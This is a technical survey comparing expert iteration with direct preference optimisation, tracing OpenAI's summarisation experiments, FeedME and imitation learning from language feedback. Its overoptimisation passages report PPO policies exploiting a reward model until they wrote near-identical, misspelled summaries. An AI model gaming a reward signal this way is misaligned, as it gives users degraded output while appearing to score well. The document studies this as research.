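# Repeated finetuning of language models on their own best outputs, compared with single-round preference optimisation

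## The two ways of training and the terms they share

Expert iteration and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods of finetuning a language model so that its answers come closer to what people want. Both start with a model that can already answer prompts, and both depend on judgements of which answers are better. In expert iteration, the model produces several answers to each prompt, a judge picks out the good ones, developers train the model on those alone, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. DPO usually takes a single pass over a fixed collection of pairs, each containing one answer that people preferred and one that they rejected. The methods therefore differ both in the number of rounds and in whether they use rejected answers in training. Comparisons often fail to separate these two differences, which makes their results hard to interpret.

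### Policies, comparisons and rewards

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, divides the scores by a number called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities and draws the next token at random according to them. A low temperature makes the model draw the most likely token almost every time, and raising it makes the draw more random. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. For any prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over answers $y$, called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Sampling means drawing answers from the policy, and these must vary for a judge to be able to choose between them.

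Supervised finetuning (SFT) is further training that raises the probability of given target answers. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the target, summed over tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Nothing in this formula refers to any other answer. Other answers become less likely only because probabilities must add up to one.

People can write target answers by hand, but this is slow. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, note that comparisons between answers are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$.

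A reward model turns such comparisons into a score for any answer. It is usually a language model with an extra output layer that yields a single number, $r(x, y)$. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 under which the chance that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

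Under the Bradley–Terry model, two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance and a lead of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l))$ over the comparisons, which pushes the preferred answer's score above the rejected one's. In *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject, Lambert describes Bradley–Terry as a useful approximation and "not a law of nature". The loss contains only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt therefore changes no predictions, so scores for different prompts need not share a scale.

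A reward model is reliable only for answers that resemble its training data. Overoptimisation is the point past which a rising reward-model score goes with falling true quality. The usual guard against it is a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood after SFT. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the drift:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

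The KL divergence of the new policy from the reference is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats. If the new policy is twice as likely as the reference to give each of its answers, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats.

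Researchers usually compare both methods with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. PPO samples a batch of answers, scores them with the reward model minus the KL penalty, and shifts the policy towards answers that did better than expected and away from those that did worse, with a limit on how far one batch can move it. It repeats this many times. In experiments on grade-school maths problems, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, drew 1,024 answers at a time and ran 4,000 gradient steps. PPO typically needs four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a critic that predicts the reward.

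### The expert-iteration loop

One round of expert iteration has four steps, and the fifth closes the loop.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Judge every answer.
3. Keep the answers that pass, and drop the rest.
4. Finetune with SFT, using the kept answers as targets.
5. Repeat from step 1 with the newly trained model.

Best-of-n stops this loop after step 3 and gives the user the top-scoring answer. It leaves the model unchanged, and each query requires n samples. Running steps 1 to 4 once is called rejection-sampling finetuning, after a statistical technique that draws from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discards the draws that fail a test. In the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert ranks it among the "most widely used yet least documented" methods in the field. It has no standard recipe, so versions differ widely.

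Versions of repeated finetuning differ first in how they judge answers. A person can do it, but every answer in every round must be judged, so a reward model is often used instead. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model to rank K answers to each prompt. Where questions have known answers, an automatic check is enough. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) kept any chain of reasoning that ended in the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) tried three methods on the same maths problems: a check of the final answer, a reward model that scored 96 complete solutions, and a reward model that chose among 96 candidates for each step of a solution before the language model went on to the next.

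The rule for keeping answers also matters. Top-1 selection, as in RAFT, keeps the best answer to each prompt, however poor it is. A threshold keeps every answer that is good enough, which may mean dozens for an easy prompt and none for a hard one. Havrilla and colleagues sampled 96 solutions per question and removed the wrong ones and the duplicates. Lambert also describes keeping the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, the best five overall include two answers to one prompt and none to another. Bradley–Terry scores need not share a scale across prompts, so this rule may favour answers because of their prompt rather than their quality. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (2024) instead adds answers to the training set at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with their reward.

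Developers must also decide which model step 4 trains. RAFT continues training the current model. STaR restarts from the original pretrained model each round to avoid overfitting, and uses the newest model only for sampling, so only the better set of answers carries over to the next round. Havrilla and colleagues found the restart crucial for the best results. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, found that it made little difference on the training task but gave much better transfer to other tasks. Developers can also keep answers from earlier rounds in the pool. Uesato and colleagues did this when they started from a model that had been through SFT, but not when they started from one that had only been prompted, because its early solutions contained too many reasoning errors to be worth imitating.

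### One round of preference optimisation

Preference optimisation trains directly on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. DPO is the best-known version. Its outline looks much like the loop above until the third step:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. Have people judge which answer is better.
3. Keep both, with a label on each.
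4. Finetune so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.
5. Stop.

Developers often skip the first two steps and reuse a public set of comparisons, whose answers came from another model. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first running SFT on the preferred answers, to bring the reference policy closer to the model that produced them.

Let $\rho(y) = \pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the number of times likelier an answer is under the policy than under the reference. The loss for one pair is then

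$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss with the reward replaced by $\beta$ times a log-ratio of probabilities. The substitution follows from the form of the optimal policy under a KL penalty. The policy therefore serves as its own reward model, and an answer's implicit reward is higher the more the policy has raised its probability relative to the reference. A larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference. Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward puts in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate.

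The two methods differ in what they store and compute. Expert iteration stores prompts and winning answers. It must generate and score a new batch in every round, though Dong and colleagues note that it can do these jobs one after another, with a single model in memory. Only the winning answers enter the loss, so best-of-96 selection discards 95 of every 96 answers. DPO stores both the winning and losing answers and generates nothing during training. It computes four log-probabilities for each pair, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, observes that developers can halve peak memory use by calculating the two from the reference policy in advance. DPO's data don't record how strong each preference is, since a narrow win and an obvious one carry the same label, and they don't include the answers the model gives once training has changed it.

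### Two choices and four methods

The number of rounds and the treatment of rejected answers are independent choices, so they form a grid.

| | Imitate the winners | Contrast winners with losers |
|---|---|---|
| One round | SFT on preferred answers; rejection-sampling finetuning | DPO |
| Many rounds | Expert iteration | Iterative DPO |

SFT on preferred answers discards the rejected answer from each comparison and trains the model once on the preferred ones. Iterative DPO trains in several rounds. In each round, the newest model samples answers, a judge sorts them into new pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the model is trained on those pairs with the DPO loss.

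Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, classify methods in a similar way, by two properties. The first is on-policy data, meaning answers sampled from the model being trained. The second is a negative gradient, meaning that the loss actively lowers the probability of some answers. PPO has both properties, and SFT on preferred answers has neither. DPO has only the negative gradient, and repeated finetuning on selected samples has only the on-policy data. The first property is closely related to the number of rounds but not the same as it. If the pairs for DPO are sampled from the model that training starts from, they are on-policy at the first gradient step and become less so with each later step. A further round replaces them with samples from the updated model.

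Expert iteration and ordinary DPO differ in both the loss and the number of rounds, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of either. If DPO has the higher win rate (the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one system's answers to another's), the rejected answers may have helped the model, perhaps enough to make up for stale data. If expert iteration wins, the reason may be fresh sampling, and a contrastive loss on the same fresh samples might have done better still. To isolate a cause, a test has to compare methods that differ in only one of these ways. Comparing SFT on preferred answers with DPO tests the loss, as does comparing expert iteration with iterative DPO. Comparing DPO with iterative DPO tests the number of rounds. The judge and the amount of sampling also have to match.

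### From board games to language models

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced the name "expert iteration" in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, where they trained a program to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their "expert" was a tree search, which tries out many continuations from a position and spends most effort on the moves that look promising. Their "apprentice" was a neural network that learned to predict, without searching, how the search would distribute its effort over the possible moves. The trained apprentice then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger and gave the apprentice something better to imitate. DeepMind independently developed the same scheme for its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

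Most language-model versions replace the tree search with a filter. Singh and colleagues describe this substitution explicitly. They sample at some temperature and keep what is correct. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) counts rejection sampling as a search algorithm, and the loop does keep its structure, because the best of many samples is usually better than a typical one and a better model yields better samples. But a filter is a weak form of search. Tree search can find a strong move that the apprentice would hardly ever have played, while a filter can only choose among answers the model has already written, and when all of them fail it leaves nothing to train on. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit, and their loop stopped improving once the model solved no new problems. They then showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led to it, and trained on that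 reasoning as if there had been no hint.

The imitation target also came to contain less information. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a search record holds the rejected alternatives, the opponent's likely replies and an estimated value for each branch. Finetuning on a filtered answer passes on only the answer. Some methods have restored the search, including *ReST-MCTS* (2024), which samples its training data through a tree search that a reward model guides step by step. The step-by-step selection of Uesato and colleagues falls between finetuning on filtered answers and tree search.

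### Overlapping names

Havrilla and colleagues use "expert iteration" for all methods that finetune on high-reward samples, which is the most useful sense of the term. Individual papers have added their own names. Gulcehre and colleagues introduced ReST (reinforced self-training) in 2023, and Singh and colleagues then simplified it into ReST-EM, named after the expectation-maximisation algorithm in statistics. RFT, also coined in 2023, refers to rejection-sampling finetuning on maths problems.

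| Name | Judge | What it keeps | Model that each round trains | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | Known answer | One solution per problem, if correct, plus hinted ones | Original model | Many |
| RFT | Known answer | Correct solutions | Starting model | One |
| RAFT | Reward model | Best of K per prompt | Current model | Many |
| ReST | Numerical reward | Everything above a threshold that rises in steps | Previous round's model | Many |
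| ReST-EM | Automatic check | Correct solutions | Original model | Many |

Best-of-n distillation means training a model, by any method, to give a single answer as good as the one best-of-n would have picked. The simplest way to attempt this is one round of top-1 selection followed by SFT, and Dong and colleagues describe RAFT as doing the same thing repeatedly. A method's name doesn't reliably indicate which loss it uses. The training stage of *ReST-RL* (2025) uses reward to select promising partial answers, then samples new endings for them and optimises those by reinforcement learning, so despite its name it does not train the model to imitate the highest-scoring answers.

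## Picking the best of several summaries, 2019 to 2020

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI published two projects in which they trained language models to summarise text by asking people which summaries they preferred. They used reinforcement learning in both. In the second, they also tried generating several summaries and keeping the best, and they measured how much they could optimise with each method before the summaries got worse.

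### Summaries as a test bed

People find it hard to specify what a good summary must contain. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues had people summarise 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged about 17 sentences, but at least three of the five annotators agreed on only 0.6 sentences per article. When the annotators all had to answer the same three questions in their summaries, the figure rose to 1.4.

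Choosing between two finished summaries is easier. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, point out that summaries are short and that bad ones usually have recognisable faults, such as invented facts or missing information. Training on short texts also takes less compute.

The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a human-written reference, so synonyms don't count as matches. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) found that three versions of ROUGE correlated with human judgement at 0.52 to 0.78 when comparing systems by their overall scores, but only at 0.32 to 0.40 on individual summaries. Best-of-n chooses among summaries of the same text, so the lower figures are the relevant ones. Even between systems, ROUGE is a poor guide to small improvements. Deutsch, Dror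 and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, estimated that its correlation with human judgement is near zero for systems whose ROUGE scores differ by the small amounts common in practice.

### Sixty thousand choices and a model that copied

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model. They trained it to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and posts from the discussion site Reddit. The Reddit dataset is called TL;DR, short for "too long; didn't read", the label under which people on the site summarise their own posts. Labellers saw four summaries of each text and picked the best, and the main models learned from 60,000 of these choices. The reward model extended Bradley–Terry from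 two options to four:

$$P(y_b \text{ is best} \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

PPO then trained the policy against this reward model, with the original model as the reference policy.

The researchers compared two ways of collecting labels. In the offline version, labellers saw only summaries from the original model. In the online version, they also labelled new summaries from the current policy during training, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels accumulated. The researchers expected the offline version to have trouble once the policy had changed, because its reward model would score summaries unlike any it had been trained on.

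Labellers did prefer the online model's summaries, in 64% of comparisons on TL;DR and 65% on the news articles, according to the main results table. The paper's introduction gives 71% for TL;DR. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says the offline version "performed poorly", but the evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs varied considerably and that they could not afford to repeat them with human labels. On TL;DR, labellers preferred the model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 in only 40% of comparisons. On two simpler tasks, continuing a story in a cheerful or a descriptive style, 5,000 offline labels did as well as 5,000 online ones. Fresh samples probably helped with summarisation, but this experiment does not show by how much. They were used to update the judge, whereas in expert iteration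 the policy imitates them.

The online model did well with labellers because it had mostly learned to copy. They preferred its summaries to the human-written references 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% on news, though it learned to skip greetings and other uninformative openings. A baseline that copied the first three sentences beat it on both datasets.

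One advantage of copying was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the model's TL;DR summaries and 29 of its news summaries made only claims that the source supported, compared with 8 and 19 for a model finetuned on the reference summaries. Labellers were instructed to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, so copying was a safe way to win. But this did not explain why labellers also ranked copied text above the references, which the researchers thought were accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labellers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied. On TL;DR, two of the researchers picked the same summary out of four about 61% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed only about 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

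Online collection made such problems harder to catch. The system had to get labels back within about 30 minutes, and by the time the labelling company identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's answers. Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed collecting a large batch of labels, training a reward model, freezing it while they trained the policy, and then collecting another batch of labels on the new policy's outputs.

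### Batches of comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues carried out this plan with larger models (1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters) in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained only on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts, because copying the opening sentences works well for news articles but badly for Reddit posts. They kept 123,169 of about three million posts, all with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, to limit the effect of length on the comparisons. More than half of the posts they kept came from one forum about relationships.

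OpenAI also changed how it worked with labellers. It hired about 80 contractors at an hourly wage, so that nobody gained by rushing, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Before reading the post and comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). Chance agreement is 50% for pairs, so these rates are not directly comparable with those from 2019.

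The researchers alternated between sending out a large batch of comparisons and retraining on everything they had collected. The published dataset has 64,832 comparisons. According to the appendix, the first reward model was trained on about 10,800 comparisons and the fourth and final one on about 64,700. The researchers chose which models to sample from as they went along, so the process was looser than a fixed loop.

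Labellers compared each model's summaries with the references. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback.

Some of this advantage came from length. Labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and OpenAI reports that the models drifted to the longest length allowed. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that used the model behind each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths to predict which summary labellers preferred. They then set that logarithm to zero to estimate the preference between summaries of equal length. The correction lowered the larger feedback model's score from 70% to 65%, and length explained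 about a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

Two other weaknesses are harder to correct for. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), nostalgebraist objected that the same labellers had apparently supplied the training preferences and judged the finished models, which favours any model tuned to their tastes. Stiennon and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not train a supervised model on good summaries written with an equal amount of labeller time, so the gap between 61% and 43% reflects both the extra human data and the training method. The rise in quality with model size does seem robust, since Huang and colleagues reproduced it on the same task with Pythia, a family of openly available models, using GPT-3.5 as the judge.

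### Best-of-n as a policy

In an appendix, Stiennon and colleagues describe best-of-n as "a simple alternative to reinforcement learning". They sampled n summaries from a supervised model, scored them with a reward model and kept the highest-scoring one. They built ten policies this way, with n ranging from 8 to 512. They sampled at temperature 0.7. At temperature zero, which they used for their final evaluations, all n summaries would have been the same.

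The selection produces a new distribution over summaries, and its KL divergence from the supervised model is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. The appendix lists these distances alongside those of the policies trained with PPO:

| Policy | KL divergence from the supervised model (nats) |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 1.2 |
| Best-of-64 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-128 | 3.9 |
| Best-of-512 | 5.2 |
| Final PPO policy, 1.3 billion parameters | 18.0 |
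| Final PPO policy, 6.7 billion parameters | 14.0 |

Going from 8 samples to 512 takes 64 times as much compute but moves the policy only 4 nats further. Stiennon and colleagues therefore call the procedure a "mildly optimized policy".

Labellers then judged the winning summaries. The second reward model was trained partly on summaries that the first had picked out of eight, and the third partly on the second's selections. For the fourth, labellers judged the third's choices from as many as 512 samples. They compared the winners with references, ordinary samples, PPO summaries and one another. About 11,900 comparisons, or 18% of the total, included at least one best-of-n summary. Such comparisons are informative because a reward model's top choices include the summaries it overrates most, and labellers' judgements can correct the next version.

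The researchers did not finetune the policy on these winning summaries. They trained their supervised models on summaries written by Reddit users, and started each PPO run from one of those models, never from an earlier PPO policy. The improvement from batch to batch was mainly in the reward model and its training data. The procedure is therefore a precursor of expert iteration rather than an example of it.

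It remained unclear whether finetuning on selected summaries would have matched PPO. In the same comment, nostalgebraist separated two ideas that the paper had tested together: collecting preferences and using reinforcement learning to act on them. nostalgebraist asked how much of the gain ordinary supervised learning could have achieved if the researchers had just added the annotations to the TL;DR data.

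### Too much optimisation

To test how far they could optimise against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of PPO policies against their third reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. Labellers then compared the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two moved in opposite directions. According to OpenAI, the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of reference summaries.

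The text became strange beyond that point. One Reddit user had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and wanted to learn gymnastics. A policy about 250 nats from its starting point began its summary with "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Summaries of other posts, about a landlord who would not repair a fridge or a roommate who kept the rent, used nearly the same sentence, with the same misspellings and a plea for help at the end. The summaries still conveyed roughly what the posts were about.

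Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to run the same kind of test on ROUGE. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) had asked whether optimising ROUGE might work just as well, making human feedback unnecessary. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can fairly compare measures on different scales. The researchers drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model and selected the best by ROUGE, by either of the two final reward models, or by an earlier one trained on about three-quarters of the data. With ROUGE, summary quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and it then fell much faster as more summaries were sampled.

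Their measurements of agreement help to explain why. They took pairs of summaries from a single model, sampled at temperature 0.7, and checked how often each measure picked the one that a labeller preferred:

| Agreement with a labeller | Pairs from the 6.7-billion supervised model | Pairs from the 6.7-billion feedback model |
|---|---|---|
| Another labeller | 71% | 60% |
| 6.7-billion reward model | 70% | 62% |
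| ROUGE | 57% | 50% |

On the better model's summaries, ROUGE did no better than chance. The reward model did as well as a second labeller in both cases, but both the reward model and the labellers became less reliable as the summaries improved. The figure for labellers on the feedback model has a standard error of about six points. The decline matters for any method that works in rounds, because each successful round makes the next outputs harder to judge.

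In the appendix, Stiennon and colleagues also compare best-of-n with PPO directly. They report that labellers found the two about equally good at the same average reward, but that PPO had moved further from the supervised model. They don't publish the data behind this result. If it holds, best-of-n reaches a given quality while staying closer to the supervised model, which would make the summaries it selects attractive targets for finetuning.

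The two sets of curves do not rule out overoptimisation with best-of-n, because even 2,048 samples move it only 6.6 nats from the original model. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* puts the typical limit for reinforcement learning in settings such as summarisation at around 10 nats, after which true quality starts to fall, and calculates that best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples to go that far. This limit is only approximate, since the final PPO policies in the 2020 work had moved 14 and 18 nats and labellers still preferred their summaries to the references. Later work, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such limits more precisely by replacing the human judges with a fixed reward model. The 2020 curves cover a single round of selection from an unchanged model, so they do not show what happens when a model is trained on the winners and selection is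 repeated.

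## Finetuning on summaries that people chose or corrected

The summarisation work of 2020 left open whether a model could match PPO by imitating summaries that a judge had picked. By early 2022, OpenAI was offering customers general-purpose models trained in much this way, although many researchers outside the company thought they were trained with reinforcement learning. A group based mainly at New York University then returned to the Reddit posts and trained a model to imitate corrected summaries instead. People wrote criticisms of imperfect summaries, a model rewrote the summaries to address them, and the rewrites became the training targets.

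### OpenAI's FeedME models

In January 2022, OpenAI made its InstructGPT models the default on its developer API. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) presents reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the core technique behind them, using the combination of a reward model and PPO that OpenAI had already used for summaries. In a footnote, OpenAI says it trained the API models on the same human data with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promises to describe in a later publication.

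OpenAI then published a short description in late 2022 on a web page titled *Model index for researchers*, which it has since taken down but which survives in an archived copy. The index calls the method FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", and defines it as supervised finetuning on human-written demonstrations and on model samples that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. It applies this label to four models: text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002, text-curie-001 and text-babbage-001. (Babbage, Curie and Davinci were successively larger versions of GPT-3, and Davinci had 175 billion parameters.) The index lists text-davinci-003 as trained with PPO against a reward model, and Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* accordingly treats it as the first true RLHF model of the group.

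FeedME finetunes on model samples that human raters score at or above a threshold, and makes no use of the rest. OpenAI never published the number of rounds, the number of demonstrations and samples, or the proportion between them, and the index does not identify the models that generated the samples. If earlier FeedME models generated them, the successive releases amounted to a slow form of expert iteration. If a model trained with PPO generated them, FeedME trained a new model to imitate behaviour that an older one had learned through PPO. *GPT is something really wide*, a guide to OpenAI's models, describes the process as distilling the best completions from all of them, which is consistent with both possibilities.

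### The wrong explanation for narrow outputs

In November 2022, a researcher writing as janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which describes odd behaviour in text-davinci-002. Mode collapse here means a drastic bias towards particular answers or phrasings. When asked whether bugs are real, the model answered in nearly the same words every time, that there was no one answer to the question. It often gave the next token a probability above 99%, even at temperature 1. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the original davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with 42 slightly more likely, while text-davinci-002 put far more probability on 97 than on other numbers. Rewording the prompt often changed which number was most likely, but that number typically still had a probability between 10% and 70%.

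Raising the temperature did not restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. When janus altered a sentence partway through an answer and let the model continue, it usually drifted back to the same ending. From this, janus concluded that training had not merely sharpened the original distribution, as a lower temperature would.

The post originally attributed the model's near-certainty about one answer to RLHF, in both its title and its text. This was a reasonable suspicion. A model minimises the supervised loss by matching the frequencies in its training data, so its answers should vary if the targets do, whereas maximising expected reward means putting all the probability on the best-scoring answer, with only the KL penalty to limit this.

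But OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with reinforcement learning. After hearing this from several sources, janus published a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, and admitted to having discussed the model's supposedly RLHF-induced habits with dozens of people over several months without anyone objecting. The observations still held, as did reports of similar habits in models that had been trained with RLHF. However, narrow outputs were no longer enough to infer reinforcement learning, because a method that only imitates chosen answers had also produced them.

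Filtering could explain some of the narrowness. If labellers gave top marks mainly to cautious, even-handed answers, a model that matched those answers perfectly would be cautious and even-handed about bugs. Filtering explains the number 97 less well, because labellers had no obvious reason to reward it.

The model may also have inherited its habits from the models that wrote its training samples. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, told janus that the highly rated samples came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. janus observed that if some of those models had been trained with RLHF and already had the same habits, RLHF would still be responsible for the habits and finetuning would only have copied them. Leike did not specify how the earlier models had been trained. A reply in the same discussion contrasts finetuning, which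 clones a fixed distribution, with reinforcement learning, in which each update uses the model's own latest outputs, so a bias can reinforce itself. By that distinction, expert iteration is more like reinforcement learning than a single round of finetuning, because every round samples from the newest model.

Jérémy Scheurer, who was using these models in his own research, replied to the correction by suggesting that someone could now compare davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 systematically. The results would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI warned in its index that models trained by the same method might have had different training data. *GPT is something really wide* traces text-davinci-002 to code-davinci-002, a model trained on code, so it differs from davinci in more than its finetuning. The same guide describes text-davinci-003 as text-davinci-002 with PPO added. If so,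 comparing those two would show the effect of using PPO after FeedME, not in place of it.

### From choosing a summary to correcting one

Scheurer's own project began from the complaint that a comparison carries little information, because it records which of two summaries is better but not what is wrong with either. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) instead used people's written criticism, which it turned into training targets. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF) and tested it on 50 times as much data. One round of the 2023 version works as follows.

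1. A model writes a summary of a Reddit post.
2. A person writes a short criticism of its most important shortcoming.
3. A model reads the post, the summary and the criticism, and writes five new versions, called refinements.
4. A model selects the refinement that best takes up the criticism.
5. Developers finetune a model on the selected refinement, with only the post as the prompt.

The prompt at step 5 does not include the criticism, so the finetuned model has to learn to write the better summary on its first attempt. If there is another round, this model writes the summaries at step 1.

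The experiments used more than one model for these steps. The FeedME model text-davinci-001 wrote the summaries and refinements and did the selection. OpenAI's API did not allow customers to finetune FeedME models, so the researchers trained davinci, the plain 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The training targets in the first round were therefore not strictly the trained model's own outputs, and the experiment combined correction with distillation from a model that already followed instructions better. Smaller models could not have done the rewriting. When the researchers asked models to delete particular offensive words from a sentence and change nothing else, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter version only 8.2%.

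For step 4, the researchers asked the FeedME model whether a refinement incorporated the criticism and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers:

$$R = \frac{p(\text{Yes})}{p(\text{Yes}) + p(\text{No})}$$

They averaged this score over five wordings of the question and kept the refinement with the highest average. They justified training on that one refinement by starting from a more general goal, a policy that gives each summary a probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$. Since they could not sample from this distribution, they sampled refinements and weighted them. The correct weight for a refinement is its target probability divided by the probability that the refinement process would produce it. They could not compute the second probability, so they assumed it was the same for every refinement. As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the best refinement gets all the weight, and the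 loss becomes the ordinary SFT loss on that refinement.

Correcting a model's outputs can produce training examples even when all of them are wrong and filtering would leave nothing to train on. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, applied ILF to short Python problems and trained only on those for which every program sampled from a 6.1-billion-parameter model had failed. People explained what was wrong with the programs, and a second copy of the model, finetuned to make repairs, corrected them. The researchers then finetuned the original model on the repairs that passed the tests. The share of new problems that it solved at the first attempt rose from 26% to 36%, whereas finetuning on the solutions supplied with the dataset lowered it to 22%.

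The researchers also see a safety advantage. Chen and colleagues call ILF a weak form of scalable oversight, which is supervision that still works when people can't perform the task themselves. They use this label because people only evaluate the outputs and don't write demonstrations. In a post about the two projects, *Imitation learning from Language Feedback*, they suggest that written feedback could also guide how a model reaches its answers and might make training safer than RLHF. The experiments measured the quality of summaries and programs and did not test these safety claims.

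### What the criticism added

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers wrote criticisms of only 100 summaries, sampled 20 refinements of each summary, and selected the refinement whose embedding (a numerical representation of a text's meaning) was closest to that of the criticism. On 100 new posts, summaries from a model finetuned on the selected refinements won 51% of comparisons with summaries written by Reddit users, with a standard error of 5 points. A model finetuned on the uncorrected summaries won 44%. The researchers also judged the results themselves.

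The larger study used 31 annotators, hired through a data-labelling company, and spent $40,000 on data collection and evaluation. For each of 5,000 posts, the same person compared two summaries, criticised a third and wrote an ideal one of up to 48 tokens. On a sample of posts, a comparison took 62 seconds on average, a criticism 183 and an ideal summary 196. ILF is motivated by the time saved when people criticise summaries instead of writing them, but on this task the saving was only about 7%.

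Before any finetuning, Scheurer and colleagues had people compare the refinements with the initial summaries on posts that they had held out from training:

| Version | Win rate against the initial summary | Fixes the main fault named in the criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement without the criticism | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Refinement with the criticism, chosen at random | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Refinement with the criticism, best of five | 69.1% | 57.4% |
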